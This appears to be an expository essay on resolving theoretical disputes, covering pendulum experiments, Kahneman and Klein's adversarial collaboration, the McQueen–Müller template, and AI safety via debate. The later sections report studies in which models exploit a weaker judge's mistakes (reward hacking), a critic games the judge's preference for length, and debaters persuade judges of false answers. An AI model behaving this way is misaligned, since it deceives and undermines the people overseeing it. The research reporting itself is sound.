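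Sometimes a better experimental design can separate the models. Suppose one agent defends the textbook pendulum law and another defends a version corrected for wide swings. If a two-metre pendulum swings 5 degrees to each side, their predictions differ by about 0.0014 seconds, far too little to measure with a hand-held stopwatch. Timing 100 swings would increase the difference to about 0.14 seconds, if the swings did not die down. Widening the swing to 60 degrees would increase it to about 0.2 seconds on a single swing.

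If no available experiment can separate the two models, the two sides can still commit to their predictions and decision rule, which takes little effort, and wait for a better instrument.

### Kahneman and Klein on expert intuition

Disputes over concepts can continue no matter how much data is collected. Suppose an experienced clinician predicts patients' outcomes better than a novice does, but worse than a simple formula. Gary Klein's colleagues usually define experts as the best people in a profession, so they could call the clinician an expert. Kahneman's colleagues compare people with the best available formula, so they would call the same performance flawed, even if both groups accepted every figure in the study.

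The two men also had different formative experiences. Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually thought of a single plan, imagined how it would unfold and acted on it. Kahneman had assessed officer candidates for the Israeli army and felt sure how each would perform, until feedback from the training school showed that his forecasts were almost worthless.

Kahneman and Klein ran no new experiment for their joint 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise: A Failure to Disagree*, in which they examined when a professional's intuition deserves trust. They agreed that the environment must be regular enough to offer reliable cues, and that the person needs long practice with quick, clear feedback. Firefighting and nursing often meet these conditions, but picking individual stocks does not. The two also agreed that a person's confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is right.

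These conditions helped Kahneman and Klein interpret existing evidence together. In a review of 136 studies that compared human judgment with formulas, the formulas did better in 63, people did better in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference. They concluded that people fall behind formulas mainly where the cues are weak, partly because people are less consistent, whereas other researchers often cite such results as proof that experts are incompetent.

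They acknowledged that other researchers had anticipated many of their conclusions, and without new data they could not show that their conditions were correct. But they had replaced a quarrel about whether to admire experts with claims that others could test, for instance by measuring how much intuition improves when feedback comes faster.

Their tastes did not change. They described their sharpest differences as "emotional rather than intellectual", and Klein still recoiled from the word "bias".

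Kahneman used a simpler format with the two former friends who had refused a joint experiment. The day before his reply to their critique was due, he proposed a joint article instead. The article began with what all three accepted and then set out their conflicting views topic by topic. He thought the result was far better for everyone than another exchange of insults.

### A template for theoretical disputes

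In July 2026, McQueen and Müller published a five-step template for disputes that experiments cannot easily resolve. One person advocates a theory and the other criticizes it. They may appoint a neutral mediator.

1. The two identify the theory's weak points and agree on what evidence or argument would change their minds.
2. The critic states and defends the strongest version of the theory, under the advocate's supervision.
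3. The critic develops objections, which the advocate also checks.
4. The advocate answers using only ideas from existing publications on the theory. They repeat steps 3 and 4 as often as necessary.
5. Either the critic concedes that the objections do not force a revision, or the advocate concedes that the theory needs new ideas.

The restriction in step 4 works a little like a locked prediction, because the advocate cannot add an assumption and pretend it was always there.

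If the critic concedes, the publishable result is the argument that saved the theory, provided it is new and not obvious. If the advocate concedes, the result is the revised theory. If the advocate can easily answer every objection from existing work, they have nothing to publish yet. Agreement is more realistic because neither person has to abandon their general position. However, a theory that needed rescuing every year would keep producing publishable revisions, even though Lakatos would have called it degenerating.

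In *Realism about the external world*, McQueen and Müller (2026) applied the template to their own dispute. Kelvin McQueen believes that a physical world exists and observers live in it. Markus Müller defends Algorithmic Idealism, which holds that each observer is fundamentally a pattern of information and that the shared physical world emerges from such patterns. In his theory, a law of chance governs which pattern an observer becomes next. Roughly, a future is more probable if a shorter computer program could generate it from the observer's present state.

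Müller's main argument concerns Boltzmann brains. If the universe lasts long enough, random fluctuations could assemble matter into brains with false memories, and these might vastly outnumber ordinary observers. Someone who reasons by counting would conclude that they are probably such a brain. But then their knowledge of physics, including the physics behind this conclusion, is probably false too. Müller replies that an observer is not located in any one of these brains, just as the number five is not located on either hand. The observer should base expectations on the law of chance, not on a count of brains, and so should expect ordinary life to continue.

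McQueen objected that the law is not well defined until Müller explains what a self is. If selves exist in addition to the patterns, the theory needs more than patterns. If they emerge from patterns, it is unclear what the probabilities apply to. McQueen argued that neither option works, and also objected to the solution for Boltzmann brains.

McQueen and Müller report that these objections led to further development of the theory, and consider their condition for success met. They leave readers to decide whether the theory has overcome the objections. An updated version of *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024) welcomes the exchange but lists questions it did not settle, which are much more specific than whether the external world is real. One is whether anyone can give a rigorous version of the theory in which observers can forget things, since the existing mathematical model assumes they never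 do. Another is whether the theory can recover the statistics of quantum physics without assuming them.

The pair also swapped roles. McQueen defended a proposal that links consciousness to the collapse of quantum states, and Müller criticised it, with Ian Durham as mediator. When they worked through a minimal example, they found that the proposal needed a surprisingly large number of extra terms. Anyone who accepts the proposal has to accept those terms too, though needing them does not refute it.

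### Debate before a judge

AI debate chooses a winner differently from adversarial collaboration, though the two may look similar. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed it as a way for people to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot check directly. Two systems receive a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A human judge then picks a winner, and each system tries to maximise its chance of winning.

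The central claim of "AI safety via debate" is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Suppose one system, Alice, overstates the number of primes below a million. Her opponent, Bob, asks for the count in each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one half is wrong, and Bob points to it. After about 20 such steps a single number remains, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. In theory, with perfect play, a judge with limited computing time could settle far harder problems this way than by checking answers directly.

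Debate works because the argument ends in something the judge can check. As Irving and colleagues note, two systems cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody reveals the coin. Similarly, when two models make identical predictions, the judge has no experimental result that could decide between them.

An adversarial collaboration uses data to choose between the predictions, however well either side argues, whereas a persuasive system can win a debate by convincing the judge of a false answer.

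### Does debate help judges find the truth?

Recent experiments have had mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, published in October 2026, reports several experiments with a total of 507 people on little-known scientific and technological subjects. About half began with a false general belief about their subject. In the main experiment, each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, accuracy did not really change (51.3 per cent before, 48.8 per cent after).

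The improvement was statistically significant, but the final accuracy was unimpressive. Based on the percentages, the main experiment had about 90 judges, so the 95 per cent interval for the final accuracy is roughly 47 to 67 per cent, which includes the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Combining several people's answers, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3 per cent.

AI judges gained less consistently from debate. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, a drop that could be chance. When panels of seven AI judges discussed their verdicts, judges in the minority were not reliably more likely to abandon a wrong answer than a correct one. In panels made up of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, they abandoned correct answers 16.5 per cent of the time and wrong ones 8.6 per cent of the time. In panels of different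 models, they abandoned correct answers 11.1 per cent of the time and wrong ones 27.8 per cent of the time.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps. One model answered a coding or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged the answer. In three of five pairings, the judge scored higher when it heard from both the answering model and the critic than when it heard from the answering model alone. The gain was 7 to 16 points on a measure that weights recognising right and wrong answers equally. In those three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge checked less once a critic had spoken. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. Five pairings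 are too few to establish a rule, but an arbiter could easily check both conditions in advance.

Training systems to win makes persuasion a greater danger. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on maths problems, using verdicts from a weaker judge model as the reward. Without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent before declining. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent and stayed high for much longer. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3 per cent, so debate closed almost half the gap. But in early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer replies and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words, though they acknowledge that some valid objections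 need more space.

A debater's own opinions can also affect how persuasively it argues. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found this effect on subjective questions, which have no answer key. A model that already leans towards a familiar theory may therefore argue better for that theory, whether or not it is true.

The accuracy figures all come from questions whose answers the researchers already knew. When no experiment separates two models, nobody can check how often the judge is right. A judge who prefers the more coherent model also has no reliable way to score coherence.

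### What the two sides can publish

For an AI-generated theory, the most useful product of such an exchange is a short joint document that lists the claims both sides accept, exactly where they disagree, and the observation that would decide between them. The two agents with different pendulum laws would agree on the period of small swings but disagree about whether the law still holds for wide ones. They would name a 60-degree swing as the deciding observation, with predicted periods of 2.84 and 3.04 seconds. The agents with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions would write "none" for the deciding observation and attach the proof that their versions are equivalent.

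An exchange can count against a model, for example by exposing a contradiction in it, but it can't provide evidence that either model is true. Even if both agents end up agreeing, they may share the same mistake. The student has no new reason to prefer either law until someone pulls the pendulum out to 60 degrees and times its swing.
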